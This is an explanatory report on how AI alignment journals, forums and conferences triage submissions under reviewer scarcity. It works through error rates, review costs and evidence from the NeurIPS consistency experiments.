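# How Alignment Research Venues Should Triage Submissions When Expert Reviewers Are Scarce

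## What is triage, and why do alignment venues need it?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose behaviour fits human values, including future systems that may be far more capable than people. The work ranges from theorems about idealised agents to experiments on commercial language models, and researchers do it in universities, AI companies and small independent organisations.

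Alignment venues receive more submissions than their experts can read closely, so they need triage, a quick first decision about which submissions get a careful reading. A submission that passes goes on to full review, in which two or more experts read the whole paper and write reports, the authors usually reply, and an editor or committee makes the final decision.

### Four kinds of venue

Alignment papers appear on forums and preprint servers, at workshops and conferences, and in journals. Many go through several of these in turn, and acceptance means something different at each.

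A forum is a website such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where researchers post work and other users comment and vote. Authors get readers the same day. Readers also see whatever problems or ideas the commenters happened to notice, which can be a lot for a popular post but is often very little for others. While planning the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, its founders complained that only the most popular informal work can count on deep expert review.

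A workshop is a small meeting, often held alongside a large conference. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 102 workshops for its December meeting and typically lets each one issue its own call for papers. An author gets a poster or a talk and some conversation, and can still revise the paper and publish it formally later. A reader learns that the organisers thought the paper worth a slot. The journal's founders rate workshops' quality filters as poor, but that rating deserves some skepticism because they were explaining why the field needed their journal.

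Journals and conferences give an author a reviewed, citable publication, which hiring committees count. Many are archival, which means they publish the version of record and the authors cannot publish the same work elsewhere. Conferences review in batches against a deadline, while journals review on a rolling schedule. The two overlap a little. For example, NeurIPS (2026) gave places at its December meeting to 88 papers that three journals had already accepted. In either case, the reader learns that a few experts read the whole paper and that somebody then judged it good enough.

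A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, for example on arXiv. The authors get a date, a stable link and something to cite, and readers get access but no assurance of quality. A preprint server's refusal can also keep a paper out of a journal. The Alignment Journal, for instance, requires each submission to be on one of five preprint servers already, with exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not take.

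### From arrival to decision

At a typical conference a submission takes this path:

1. The paper arrives and the chairs check that it follows the rules. NeurIPS warns authors that irrelevant or duplicate papers risk rejection at this point. So, under the handbook that NeurIPS (2026) issues to authors and reviewers, does an out-of-date author profile.
2. An editor or senior committee member takes a quick look and decides whether the paper deserves reviewers. This is triage.
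3. An area chair, a senior committee member who oversees the review of a group of papers, sees that it gets suitable reviewers, usually about three.
4. The reviewers read the paper and write reports, and the authors reply.
5. The area chair weighs the reports and the reply, and the committee accepts or rejects.

A rejection before step 3 is a desk rejection, meaning that an editor or chair turns the paper down without assigning any reviewer. Some conferences use a version called summary rejection, in which senior committee members skim each paper and reject the ones that look hopeless. Others triage during step 4 through two-phase review. Every paper gets a few reviews, and only the papers that those reviewers did not clearly reject get more.

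Steps 1 and 2 are different kinds of judgment, but an editor may well do both in one sitting. The number of desk rejections alone is therefore hard to interpret, because a duplicate submission and a promising paper rejected for its dull abstract count the same.

Journals follow much the same path with different job titles. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal had opened to all authors in October 2026. A senior editor there usually recruits an action editor, whose role resembles an area chair's. Jess Riedel, one of the managing editors, expects the editors to desk-reject weak submissions by hand for now, which mostly spares reviewers from reading them. The founders also planned to announce a paper publicly only after it passed that stage. Authors will probably be grateful, but this policy means outsiders cannot see which submissions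 the editors rejected.

Fast rejections also help authors. Those who submitted to NeurIPS by the 6 May 2026 deadline had to wait until 24 September for a decision, and anyone whose paper had no chance of acceptance would rather have been told in May.

### The arithmetic of scarcity

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, put a price on full review at a large conference. They assume three reviewers per paper and two hours per review, which makes six expert hours per paper. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, so:

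30,709 papers × 3 reviewers × 2 hours ≈ 184,000 hours

That is 92 years of one researcher's time, at 2,000 working hours a year. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers, so about three-quarters of the hours went to papers it rejected.

The load is growing quickly. NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 submissions according to RIKEN AIP (2025), a Japanese research centre that reports its researchers' successes at these conferences. By the same formula, one year's growth added about 55,000 hours. ICML, another machine-learning conference, received 23,918 submissions in 2026 (RIKEN AIP, 2026), which adds a further 144,000 hours. The two conferences draw on much the same community.

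The figure of two hours per review is an assumption. If a proper review takes four hours, every total above doubles. The totals also exclude area chairs' time. Two hours is probably too low for theoretical alignment work. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, and its founders' early plan was to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. If a review took two hours, that would be an unusually high rate of $250 to $1,000 an hour.

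The supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past years' best reviewers, to assess its 2026 workshop proposals, and recruited 353. Many conferences now rely on reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other submissions as a condition of submitting their own. But Arbuzov and colleagues cite a count by ICLR, another large conference, which found that about a fifth of its 2026 submissions came without a reciprocal reviewer.

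Alignment venues handle far fewer papers, but their need for triage depends on the ratio of papers to willing experts. Suppose a journal has 30 experts who will each review for 20 hours a year. Those 600 hours are enough to review 100 papers fully, with three reviewers spending two hours each on every paper. If 250 papers arrive, 150 of them can't get a full review, and the editors can choose which ones. If the editors send out everything instead, each reviewer has only 48 minutes per paper, so no paper gets a full review, even though the journal hasn't announced a change. On forums, no editor chooses, and whether a post gets a close reading depends on its popularity.

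The inflow of papers is also unlikely to slow. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October 2026 despite a new cap on authors, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### Two errors and two error rates

Triage can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection occurs when triage rejects a submission that full review would have accepted. A false acceptance occurs when triage sends a submission to full review, which then rejects it.

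A hypothetical venue receives 1,000 submissions, of which full review would accept 200. Triage rejects 400 submissions, including 20 that full review would have accepted. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Full review would accept | Full review would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage rejects | 20 (false rejections) | 380 (correct rejections) | 400 |
| Triage passes on | 180 (correct passes) | 420 (false acceptances) | 600 |
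| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two errors have different consequences. The 420 false acceptances use up 2,520 expert hours, but full review follows triage and keeps the bad papers from being published. A wrongly rejected paper gets no further review. But on a forum or a preprint server, the quick look is usually the only one, so a false acceptance goes straight to readers.

How bad are 20 false rejections? There are two ways to express them as a rate:

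- Error rate among rejects = false rejections ÷ all triage rejections = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%
- Share of good papers lost = false rejections ÷ all submissions that full review would accept = 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

Both rates count the same 20 papers. An editor who wants to know how often a rejection was a mistake should look at the 5%. An author with a good paper, who wants to know the chance of losing it to a skim, should look at the 10%. One rate converts into the other:

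share of good papers lost = error rate among rejects × (number triage rejects ÷ number full review would accept)

In the example, the bracket is 400 ÷ 200, so the second rate is double the first. The gap widens at a more selective venue. If full review would accept only 100 of 1,000 papers, and triage rejects 600 with the same 5% error rate, then triage rejects 30 of the 100 good papers, even though 95% of its rejections are correct at both venues.

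Random rejection is a useful baseline. If an editor at the first venue rejected 400 papers at random, the error rate among rejects would be about 20%, because 20% of all submissions are good. At the selective venue it would be about 10%. An error rate of 5% is therefore a quarter of the chance rate at the first venue but half of it at the selective one.

Reports usually give only the error rate among rejects, probably because it can be calculated from the rejected papers alone, which is where anyone checking triage starts. A venue can estimate this rate with an audit sample, by sending some randomly chosen triage-rejected submissions to full review anyway and counting how many the reviewers accept. Arbuzov and colleagues propose auditing 5% of the papers that their first screen would cut, about 300 a year at NeurIPS's size, although in their design those papers go to a round of short readings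 rather than straight to full review.

Calculating the share of good papers lost also requires the number of papers that passed triage and were accepted after full review. The venue always has this number, though an outsider tracing a journal's rejects may not. In the example, 5% of 400 rejects is 20 good papers lost, and the venue accepted 180, so it lost 20 of 200 good papers, or 10%. Venues may be reluctant to report this share because the first rate, the percentage of rejects that were good, looks better whenever triage rejects more papers than full review would accept.

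A real case shows how much can hide in the missing row of the table. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. Its staff assessed them all, shortlisted 101 for full proposals and in-depth expert review, and funded 60. Nobody knows how many of the other 700 or so would have won money after the same in-depth review. If the answer is 1%, the shortlisting lost 7 projects, about a tenth of the fundable ones. If it is 5%, it lost 35, which is more than a third. (A fixed budget could not have paid for them all, but some might have displaced weaker winners.)

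### Three yardsticks for a false rejection

All of this uses full review as the standard for which papers are good. Two other standards are also in use, and whether a rejection counts as false can depend on which one is applied.

The most practical of them is the decision full review would reach, because an audit sample measures it directly and within months. But full review also makes mistakes. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. A different set of reviewers would therefore also have rejected some of the papers counted as "false rejections".

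Better agreement between reviewers would not entirely fix this, since they can agree and still be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference whose reviewers all respond to polish, such as fluent prose and handsome figures, as well as to quality. With this shared bias, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept rose from 50% to 56%, but the acceptance rate for papers ranking between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality fell from 75% to 66%. They assumed the size of the effect, so only its direction means much. A triage editor who predicted those reviewers' decisions perfectly would score zero false rejections but share their bias toward polish.

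The second measure is later impact, meaning whether the rejected paper later appeared elsewhere and how often other researchers cited it. This measure does not depend on the opinions of the venue's own reviewers, and anyone willing to wait can collect the data. But citations follow attention, and the Alignment Journal's founders observe that trends and hype can misdirect attention on forums and preprint servers. They are also wary of anyone's ability, including their own, to judge a paper's long-term effect on the world.

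Rejection also changes the outcome being measured. Some authors improve a rejected paper, so its later success is partly due to revisions the editor never saw. Others give up, and the lack of citations then seems to vindicate the editor. And a venue may not be selecting for impact. The Alignment Journal declines benchmark papers by policy, so if one of them later collects a thousand citations, the journal made no mistake by its own standards.

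The third yardstick is whether the paper was in fact correct and valuable, which is closest to what everybody wants to know. The Alignment Journal's version of this standard requires that the claims be worthy of belief, that the article advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and that some alignment researchers currently have nothing better to read. Correctness can sometimes be settled, since a computer can check a formal proof and a second team can rerun an experiment. Value is harder to settle because it depends on who is reading and when. Under the journal's criteria, it is not an error to reject a correct paper that is of no use to anyone this year.

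This yardstick is hard to apply because somebody has to do the expert reading that the venue was short of to begin with, and then persuade other experts of the paper's worth. In practice, people mostly use reviewers' verdicts or citations instead, and these can both be wrong about the same paper. Suppose a venue's triage rejects a badly written paper with a correct impossibility theorem showing that a popular safety method cannot work. If full review would have rejected the paper too, and nobody cites it for six years while other groups keep trying the method, the rejection will look correct by both measures.

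## How do alignment venues screen submissions today?

Alignment venues screen submissions mostly by hand, with a few people applying written rules that leave them plenty of discretion. The AI Alignment Forum, the Alignment Journal and the organisers of ILIAD, a conference series for mathematical alignment research, have each publicly explained how they handle submissions. None publishes an error rate for its screening. Their rules, the complaints about those rules and a few small numbers suggest what kinds of mistake they are likely to make, but not how often they make them.

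### The Alignment Forum's queue

Everything on the AI Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but only some LessWrong posts appear on the Forum. Members post to the Forum directly. Posts and comments from non-members enter a review queue, and the moderators promise a decision within three days. If they reject a submission, they give an explanation of at least one sentence. In the meantime the post goes up on LessWrong, where anyone can read and discuss it, and it stays there whatever the moderators decide.

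A wrong rejection therefore harms an author much less here than at a journal. The author loses the Forum's readers and some prestige but still has a public post, which may get comments the same day. Rejected posts also stay public, so outsiders could check the moderators' judgment, but they would need the moderators' list of rejections because many LessWrong posts were never candidates for the Forum.

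The rule seems to have grown out of an argument in 2021, when a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, complained publicly that three membership applications had gone unanswered. The student had co-written a long review of the interpretability literature, with summaries of 70 papers, but a co-author who was already a member had to post it, and the student could not answer comments on it. The student argued that outsiders could not tell what the standard was, and that academics who already thought AI safety a fringe subject would take a closed forum as confirmation.

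A moderator apologised and then defended most of the policy. Members can promote other people's posts to the Forum, so being a member is closer to being an editor than an author. The team invited only people with a long record of work it trusted. It treated applications as background for its next round of invitations and did not plan to answer them. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before setting up the Forum had said they would not take part in an open one.

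The moderator also argued against a submission queue, saying that giving feedback on every item would keep two or three people busy full-time and that authors might spend dozens of hours on a post only to learn that the Forum did not want it. The student replied that people would surely resent a one-sentence reason less than no reason. Before the discussion ended, the moderator changed position and proposed a queue with a three-day limit, which the team would drop if it proved too much work. The current rule includes both the three-day limit and a one-sentence reason, so the workload was presumably manageable. At the time, the moderator was getting only one or two requests for promotion a month and thought ten times as many would be easy to handle.

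The student had also asked for acceptance rates or examples of a good enough track record. The moderator replied that the team had considered and rejected the student, but that it might have a blind spot. Much interpretability work appeared in ordinary computer science venues, which the moderators did not follow closely. Interpretability has since become one of the largest parts of alignment research. If the moderators did have that blind spot, they would have undervalued a whole subfield, and a three-day deadline would not correct that. The wider membership offered little protection either, since a few members did almost all the promoting.

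### Reviewing posts after they appear

Acceptance to the Forum does not lead to full review. The nearest substitute is LessWrong's yearly review, in which users nominate, review and vote on older posts. One year the organisers also allowed nominations of alignment work from outside the site, though they hardly advertised this. One organiser later complained that prominent alignment researchers from several schools of thought had done little of the reviewing.

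Some of those researchers doubted that the reviews would be good. One, whom the organisers had taken for a supporter, thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix confused or badly argued posts, and saw no sign that they would. This researcher expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. Authors needed someone to check the details, and typical commenters did not seem to know enough machine learning to do that for a machine-learning paper.

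Another commenter reasonably objected that reviewers can catch errors without making fewer mistakes than the authors, as long as they make different ones. The sceptic accepted this in principle but still predicted that reviewers wouldn't catch much. Neither side had data. This matters for triage because there is little point in saving expert attention for full review if full review doesn't find the errors.

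The sceptic was giving authors detailed private feedback, mostly on papers, and guessed that making it public would take ten times the work, because a public review has to make sense to strangers. So some of the field's best reviewing happens before submission, and editors don't see it. An editor could learn about some of this feedback by asking authors who has read the draft and what those readers objected to.

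Others in the same discussion blamed the existing journals and conferences. They said that a four-month turnaround counted as fast and that few of the reviewers knew anything about alignment. One researcher wanted a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews, desk-reject within a week and return first reviews within two weeks.

### What ILIAD's proceedings showed

The first ILIAD conference, in 2024, had about 120 attendees and led to a volume of nine papers. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers' account of the experience, reports that the volume took more than eight months and that the organisers thought it should take two at most.

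The organisers had given each submitting author two randomly chosen papers to review. As a result, people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the organisers found it hard to hold papers to a consistent standard. This is the simplest form of the reciprocal reviewer system. It guarantees enough reviewers, but alignment theory ranges from decision theory to statistical physics, and a random author from one field can't properly assess a proof from the other.

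The organisers say the proceedings received about 25 submissions. If that figure describes the first volume, they accepted a little over a third. Three two-hour reviews of each of 25 papers take 150 hours, which a conference of 120 people can manage, so the number of submissions wasn't the problem. The organisers lacked the right reader for each paper, and desk-rejecting half the submissions would have helped only a little with that.

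For the second volume, attached to the August 2025 conference ODYSSEY, the organisers said they would consider a paper if its topic was worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better. They therefore preferred to avoid nearly all interpretability papers, which already had good venues. They would also rather review a worthwhile paper imperfectly than leave it unreviewed. This test is sensible because most of the authors it turns away can submit elsewhere, so a mistaken rejection does less harm.

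ODYSSEY also paid its reviewers. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, and for each accepted paper one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the same circle, gives the average cost:

2.5 reviews × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

Rejected papers got no reviewer abstract, so they presumably cost about $750 each.

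It is unclear whether paying reviewers helped. They sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The payment may have prompted the reports, which would suggest that editors should pay for the whole exchange and not only the report. The conference deadline may have prompted them instead, and the journal's founders admit they can't tell which. When the founders wrote this, no reviewer had yet been paid or had answered a survey about the payment, and there was no unpaid group for comparison. ODYSSEY shows that an alignment venue can find two or three reviewers per paper at about $300 a review, but not that paid reviewers judge papers better.

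The reviewer abstracts look more promising. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but very few did. The published examples are also more candid than authors' own abstracts usually are. An anonymous reviewer described one paper's main result as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Another reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that a decision theory paper's theorems rested on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for novel mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic.

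### What the Alignment Journal rejects at the desk

The Alignment Journal has the most detailed screening rules of the three. Its three criteria for acceptance are correctness, insight and value:

- Correctness includes candour. Authors must state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if need be.
- Insight means understanding, so higher benchmark scores don't suffice, but a good synthesis of known results can.
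- Value means value to researchers now. Being useful to somebody someday is not enough.

If a paper fails these criteria, the editors decline it without review. They list the common cases, and the right-hand column below shows what an editor has to decide in each.

| Type of submission | What the editor must judge before declining it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark or dataset paper | Only that it is one |
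| Interpretability result | Whether it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Evaluation of a model's capabilities or propensities | Whether it comes with a theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Training technique | Whether it has a principled basis or rests mainly on performance |
| Attack or defence | Whether it engages with theory |
| Agenda or position essay | Whether its technical or conceptual contribution is strong |
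| Survey | Whether its synthesis is deep |

An editor can usually recognise a benchmark paper from the title. Other papers take some reading, and reviewers argue about what counts as "strong" or "deep" even after finishing a paper. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, an early submission, goes through more than twenty proposed methods for keeping control of a superintelligent AI and concentrates on their limitations. It passed desk screening, but another editor, in a hurry, could have seen a long list of methods and rejected it.

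The journal also suggests a quick test, which is to consider whether a paper's claim would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark. An impossibility theorem passes easily. But the editors also welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. A careful study of one model's deception might seem to fail the test unless the same behaviour is found in other models, so two conscientious editors could easily disagree about it.

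Correctness is the hardest criterion for an editor to judge at the desk, because a quick look is not enough to check a forty-page proof. Unless an error is glaring, the editor decides based on insight and value, which are more subjective, and leaves correctness to the reviewers. This seems unavoidable, but it means that an editor can reject a paper with a correct and important theorem because the introduction undersells it.

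Some rejections have nothing to do with quality. The journal is currently unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, AI governance or security engineering, though it may do so later. Riedel gives two reasons for keeping the scope narrow. The journal can only review a field well if it has a good editor in that field, and a new technical journal that publishes work with less objective standards may look soft. The second reason concerns the journal's reputation and tells an author nothing about the paper. Anyone who later measures the journal's false rejections should count decisions about scope separately. (Which authors such rules shut out is a question for a later section.)

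Riedel points to *Quantum* as an example of editors screening submissions by hand. It is a physics journal about ten years old that runs on volunteer effort and readily waives its fees. It doesn't seem to have been overwhelmed by bad papers, and the ones it sends Riedel to review are of reasonable quality, so desk rejection appears to be enough. That is encouraging about false acceptances. But reviewers see only the papers that editors send them, so Riedel's experience would be the same if *Quantum*'s editors were also rejecting many good ones.

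### Who decides, and who hears appeals

Eight senior editors have authority over the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions and supervise the action editors who run most of the reviews. Two managing editors handle operations and defer to the senior editors on scholarly questions. Seven senior researchers sit on an advisory board and don't normally handle papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors.

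All the senior editors consider each appeal together. This protects authors from one editor's blind spot, but if eight editors each spend 45 minutes on an appeal, they use six hours, as much as three two-hour reviews of the paper. The board can manage this only if appeals are rare. Appeals are also a poor measure of errors, since they come from the most confident or stubborn authors, while less confident authors with good papers go elsewhere.

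Two other rules soften a desk rejection. The journal requires a preprint, so readers can still find the paper after the editors reject it. The preprint must carry the authors' names, so the editors know whose work they are judging. The journal also announces submissions publicly only after the desk stage, which keeps desk rejections private. Rejection after full review is more exposed, because if a listed paper is never published, anyone can infer that the reviewers rejected it or the authors withdrew it. The founders worried that this would deter authors, but by their account most of the feedback has been positive. It is odd, though, that outsiders can trace only the rejections that followed a close reading by experts.

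### Getting more out of each reviewer

The journal's founders consider reviewers' attention the scarce resource. To make the most of it, they want to pay reviewers, find people who already want to read a given paper, and publish more of what reviewers learn.

The range of $500 to $2,000 per review came with a sample schedule. The Alignment Journal would pay $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, and double that for an excellent review. A reviewer would earn another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper:

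- An ordinary review within three weeks earns $100 + $400 + $100 = $600.
- An excellent review within two weeks, plus the reviewer abstract, earns 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for review, given that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, full review of 100 submissions would cost $300,000, and desk-rejecting half of them would save $150,000. Paying reviewers makes part of the reviewer shortage a funding problem, which is easier to solve, but it doesn't remove the need for triage.

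Paying reviewers more for longer papers also gives editors a new reason to reject those papers. Under the sample schedule, three ordinary reviews cost $900 for a 10-page paper and $3,900 for a 60-page paper, before any bonuses. The founders recognise that an editor on a budget would favour short papers, and they think this can be appropriate because long papers take longer to review. They may be right about a long paper with a small result, but the journal exists partly for careful foundational work that conferences handle badly, and such work is often long. The founders suggest capping the number of pages that count towards pay, which would help.

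Paying reviewers has other problems. The editor would judge which reviews are excellent, and might be generous to friends. Some experts can't accept the money, including foreign graduate students on education visas and most government employees, such as UK AISI staff. The journal plans to let them direct their fee to a charity instead, but its founders concede that this is a much weaker incentive. The field is small, so a weaker incentive for even one large government institute matters.

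Self-nomination may be the more useful idea, and it takes almost nothing to run. The journal's website lists each paper that has passed desk review, next to a button that any researcher can use to volunteer as a reviewer. The editors then vet volunteers as they would any other reviewer. SciPost Physics, a successful newer journal, already lists the papers it has under review and invites reports from any researcher. Volunteers are likely to care about the papers they choose, and the best-qualified reviewer may be someone the editor has never heard of. Some volunteers will be the author's friends or rivals, but the founders argue that this bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers, which journals have tolerated for decades.

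But the editor makes the desk decision before listing a paper for volunteers, so if the editor rejects an unusual paper, a specialist who would have recognised its importance doesn't get the chance to say so.

Reviewer abstracts are similarly limited, because they save other experts' time only on accepted papers. Normally a reviewer spends hours on a paper and the public learns only that the journal accepted it. A reviewer abstract of a few paragraphs also tells readers the paper's caveats, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. If the authors object to the wording and can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper. When reviewers find a fatal flaw, their reports stay confidential by default, so readers of the preprint may have to find it themselves. The planned rules would let reviewers post adapted versions of their own comments, though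 few seem likely to do so after a rejection.

### First figures from the journal

The Alignment Journal's general opening came on schedule in October 2026. The journal had kept payment, the bonus for early reviews, and the reviewer abstracts, which are now called review summaries. On 22 October, the day the founders announced the opening on LessWrong, it listed four papers under review. Those papers needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two of the papers had none.

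It would be unfair to read much into this, because the four papers probably came from authors whom the editors had invited before opening submissions to everyone, and some may have been posted only days earlier. Still, the editors had not yet filled even nine reviewer places, despite offering pay and publicly calling for volunteers, so they have reason to be careful about how many papers they send out for review.

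The list includes only papers that passed, so outsiders can't tell how selective desk review is without the number of submissions and desk rejections. This may change, because the founders have promised to publish aggregate data about the process. The measures they have mentioned are turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. A journal could do well on all three while desk-rejecting a good paper every month, since quick rejections shorten turnaround times and reduce reviewers' workload.

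## How consistent is full review?

Full review, the usual standard for judging triage, is only moderately consistent. At NeurIPS, two committees that read the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. Reviewers for journals and funders are no more consistent.

### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence comes from two experiments by the conference's program chairs. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the chairs had two separate committees review a random sample of about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions.

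Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. Submitting authors knew about the second copy and replied to both sets of reviews, but the committees didn't know that any paper had been duplicated.

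| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted (split decisions) | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, including withdrawals | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions, as a share of papers | 26% | 23% |
| Share of splits that chance would give | 38% | 35% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

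In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, or 22.7% on average. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of them. The real committees disagreed on 23%, about a third less than chance would produce.

Consistency hardly changed between the two experiments, although submissions grew more than fivefold. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, also found no robust trend at ICLR, where submissions grew about 24-fold from 2017 to 2025. Huang had no duplicate reviews and instead estimated from public scores that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. That estimate is probably a little low. When Huang adjusted the method to match NeurIPS 2021, it gave 22%, while the experiment had found 27% (excluding withdrawn papers).

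In the 2021 experiment, some authors put most of their effort into answering whichever committee had scored their paper higher, and for 50 papers they answered only that committee. This could have pushed the two decisions apart, but only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so it can't explain many of the 203 split decisions.

### The 15% benchmark

About half the acceptances would change in a rerun, but a more useful number for triage is how often a new committee would accept a paper that the old one rejected. It follows from the 2021 counts:

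- The committees made 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances. Taking away the 203 splits leaves 198, which is 99 papers accepted twice.
- Committee A rejected 882 − 206 = 676 papers. Committee B accepted 195 − 99 = 96 of these, or 14%.
- Committee B rejected 882 − 195 = 687 papers. Committee A accepted 206 − 99 = 107 of these, or 16%.
- Together, that is 203 reversals of 1,363 rejections, or 14.9%.

Suppose committee A were a triage editor and committee B were full review. B would have accepted about 15% of the papers A rejected, and A would have rejected about 51% of the papers B accepted. With random rejection, those figures would be 23% and 77%. So if full review would have accepted 15% of a venue's triage rejects, its triage has done as well on this measure as a full review by several experts.

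That standard is lenient, though, because a committee has to reject borderline papers as well as hopeless ones, while triage is supposed to reject only the papers that look worst. A triage process with a 15% error rate is making mistakes on what should be the easy cases.

The 15% figure also includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, counted as rejected by both committees. Excluding them gives 203 ÷ 1,127, or 18%. A venue that leaves withdrawn papers out of its own audit should compare its result with the 18%.

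### What the committees disagreed about

Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could easily go the other way. If splits involving those decisions count as agreement, the share of splits falls from 23% to 16%. The program chairs later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of split papers and got feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the area chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right.

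But some splits were more serious. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. This kind of split is the most worrying for alignment theory, where a paper may be worthless if its main proof fails.

Reviewers seem to miss a great deal. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the 2021 reviews into separate criticisms. Only about a third also came up in the other committee's reviews. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise. They also found that the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms. The true figure is probably lower, because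 the language model checked the criticisms against the final versions, in which authors may have already fixed some of the problems.

Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from differences in taste. Co-authors presumably know their own papers well, but when the 2021 chairs asked them to rank papers they had written together, they disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

### Shared quality plus noise

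A simple model explains most of these results. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

They fitted this to about 6,000 scores from 2014. Once they removed the harshness term, shared quality and personal opinion each made up about half of the remaining variation.

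A committee averages several reviewers, so some of the personal opinion cancels out. If *r* is the shared fraction of one reviewer's score, then the average scores of two committees with *k* reviewers each should correlate at

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* at 0.5 and three reviewers, R is 0.75, but the real committees reached only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence's simulated committees were also more consistent than the real ones. Each accepted about 63% of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 50% for the real committees. Cortes and Lawrence note that a sample of 166 papers could produce a gap that large by chance, but the larger 2021 sample gave 0.59, so the gap is probably real. Huang, whose own model also overestimates consistency, suggests that this happens because reviewers of a paper read each other's reports and discuss them. Their scores converge, and the model counts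 the convergence as quality. From the 2021 correlation, Huang estimates *r* at about 0.26 if papers had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three, which means roughly 70% of a single reviewer's score is noise.

The calculations below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that two committees' scores correlate as they did in 2021. Under these assumptions, at the real acceptance rate, the committees would disagree on 22% of papers and their lists of accepted papers would overlap by 51%. The experiment found 23% and 49%, so the model is close enough to be useful.

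**Clear rejects are easier to identify than the best papers.** Committee B would reject about 97% of the papers that committee A scores in the lowest fifth, but would accept only about 53% of those that A scores in the highest fifth. Scores are equally noisy at both ends, but the acceptance threshold falls in the top quarter, so a much smaller error can change the decision on a good paper than on a weak one. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a synthesis of 52 published experiments, also concludes that peer review filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work.

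This is encouraging for triage, and it gives a stricter benchmark than 15%. If committee A rejected only the 40% of papers it scored lowest, committee B would accept about 6% of those rejects. An editor who rejects 40% of submissions after a skim is therefore doing as well as a full committee if a second committee would accept about 6% of the papers the editor rejected.

**Greater selectivity makes acceptance more arbitrary.** Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 2021 under stricter and looser acceptance rules. The last column adds the model's figure.

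| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | By chance | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3% | 89% | 97% | 74% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16% | 63% | 84% | 55% |
| As in 2021 | 23% | 51% | 77% | 49% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34% | 43% | 66% | 40% |

Excellent papers are rare, so as a venue raises its acceptance threshold, a larger share of the papers it accepts are merely good ones that got lucky. The real committees agreed even less than the model predicted on the very top papers. One chose 29 for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that these choices also depend on breadth of interest, which is more a matter of taste. An alignment venue that accepted only its top 5% would probably be choosing among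 good papers largely by luck, even if acceptance looked prestigious.

**Extra reviews help slowly.** With *r* at 0.26 and the 2021 acceptance rate, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept rises like this:

| Reviewers per committee | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both | 34% | 41% | 51% | 61% | 71% |

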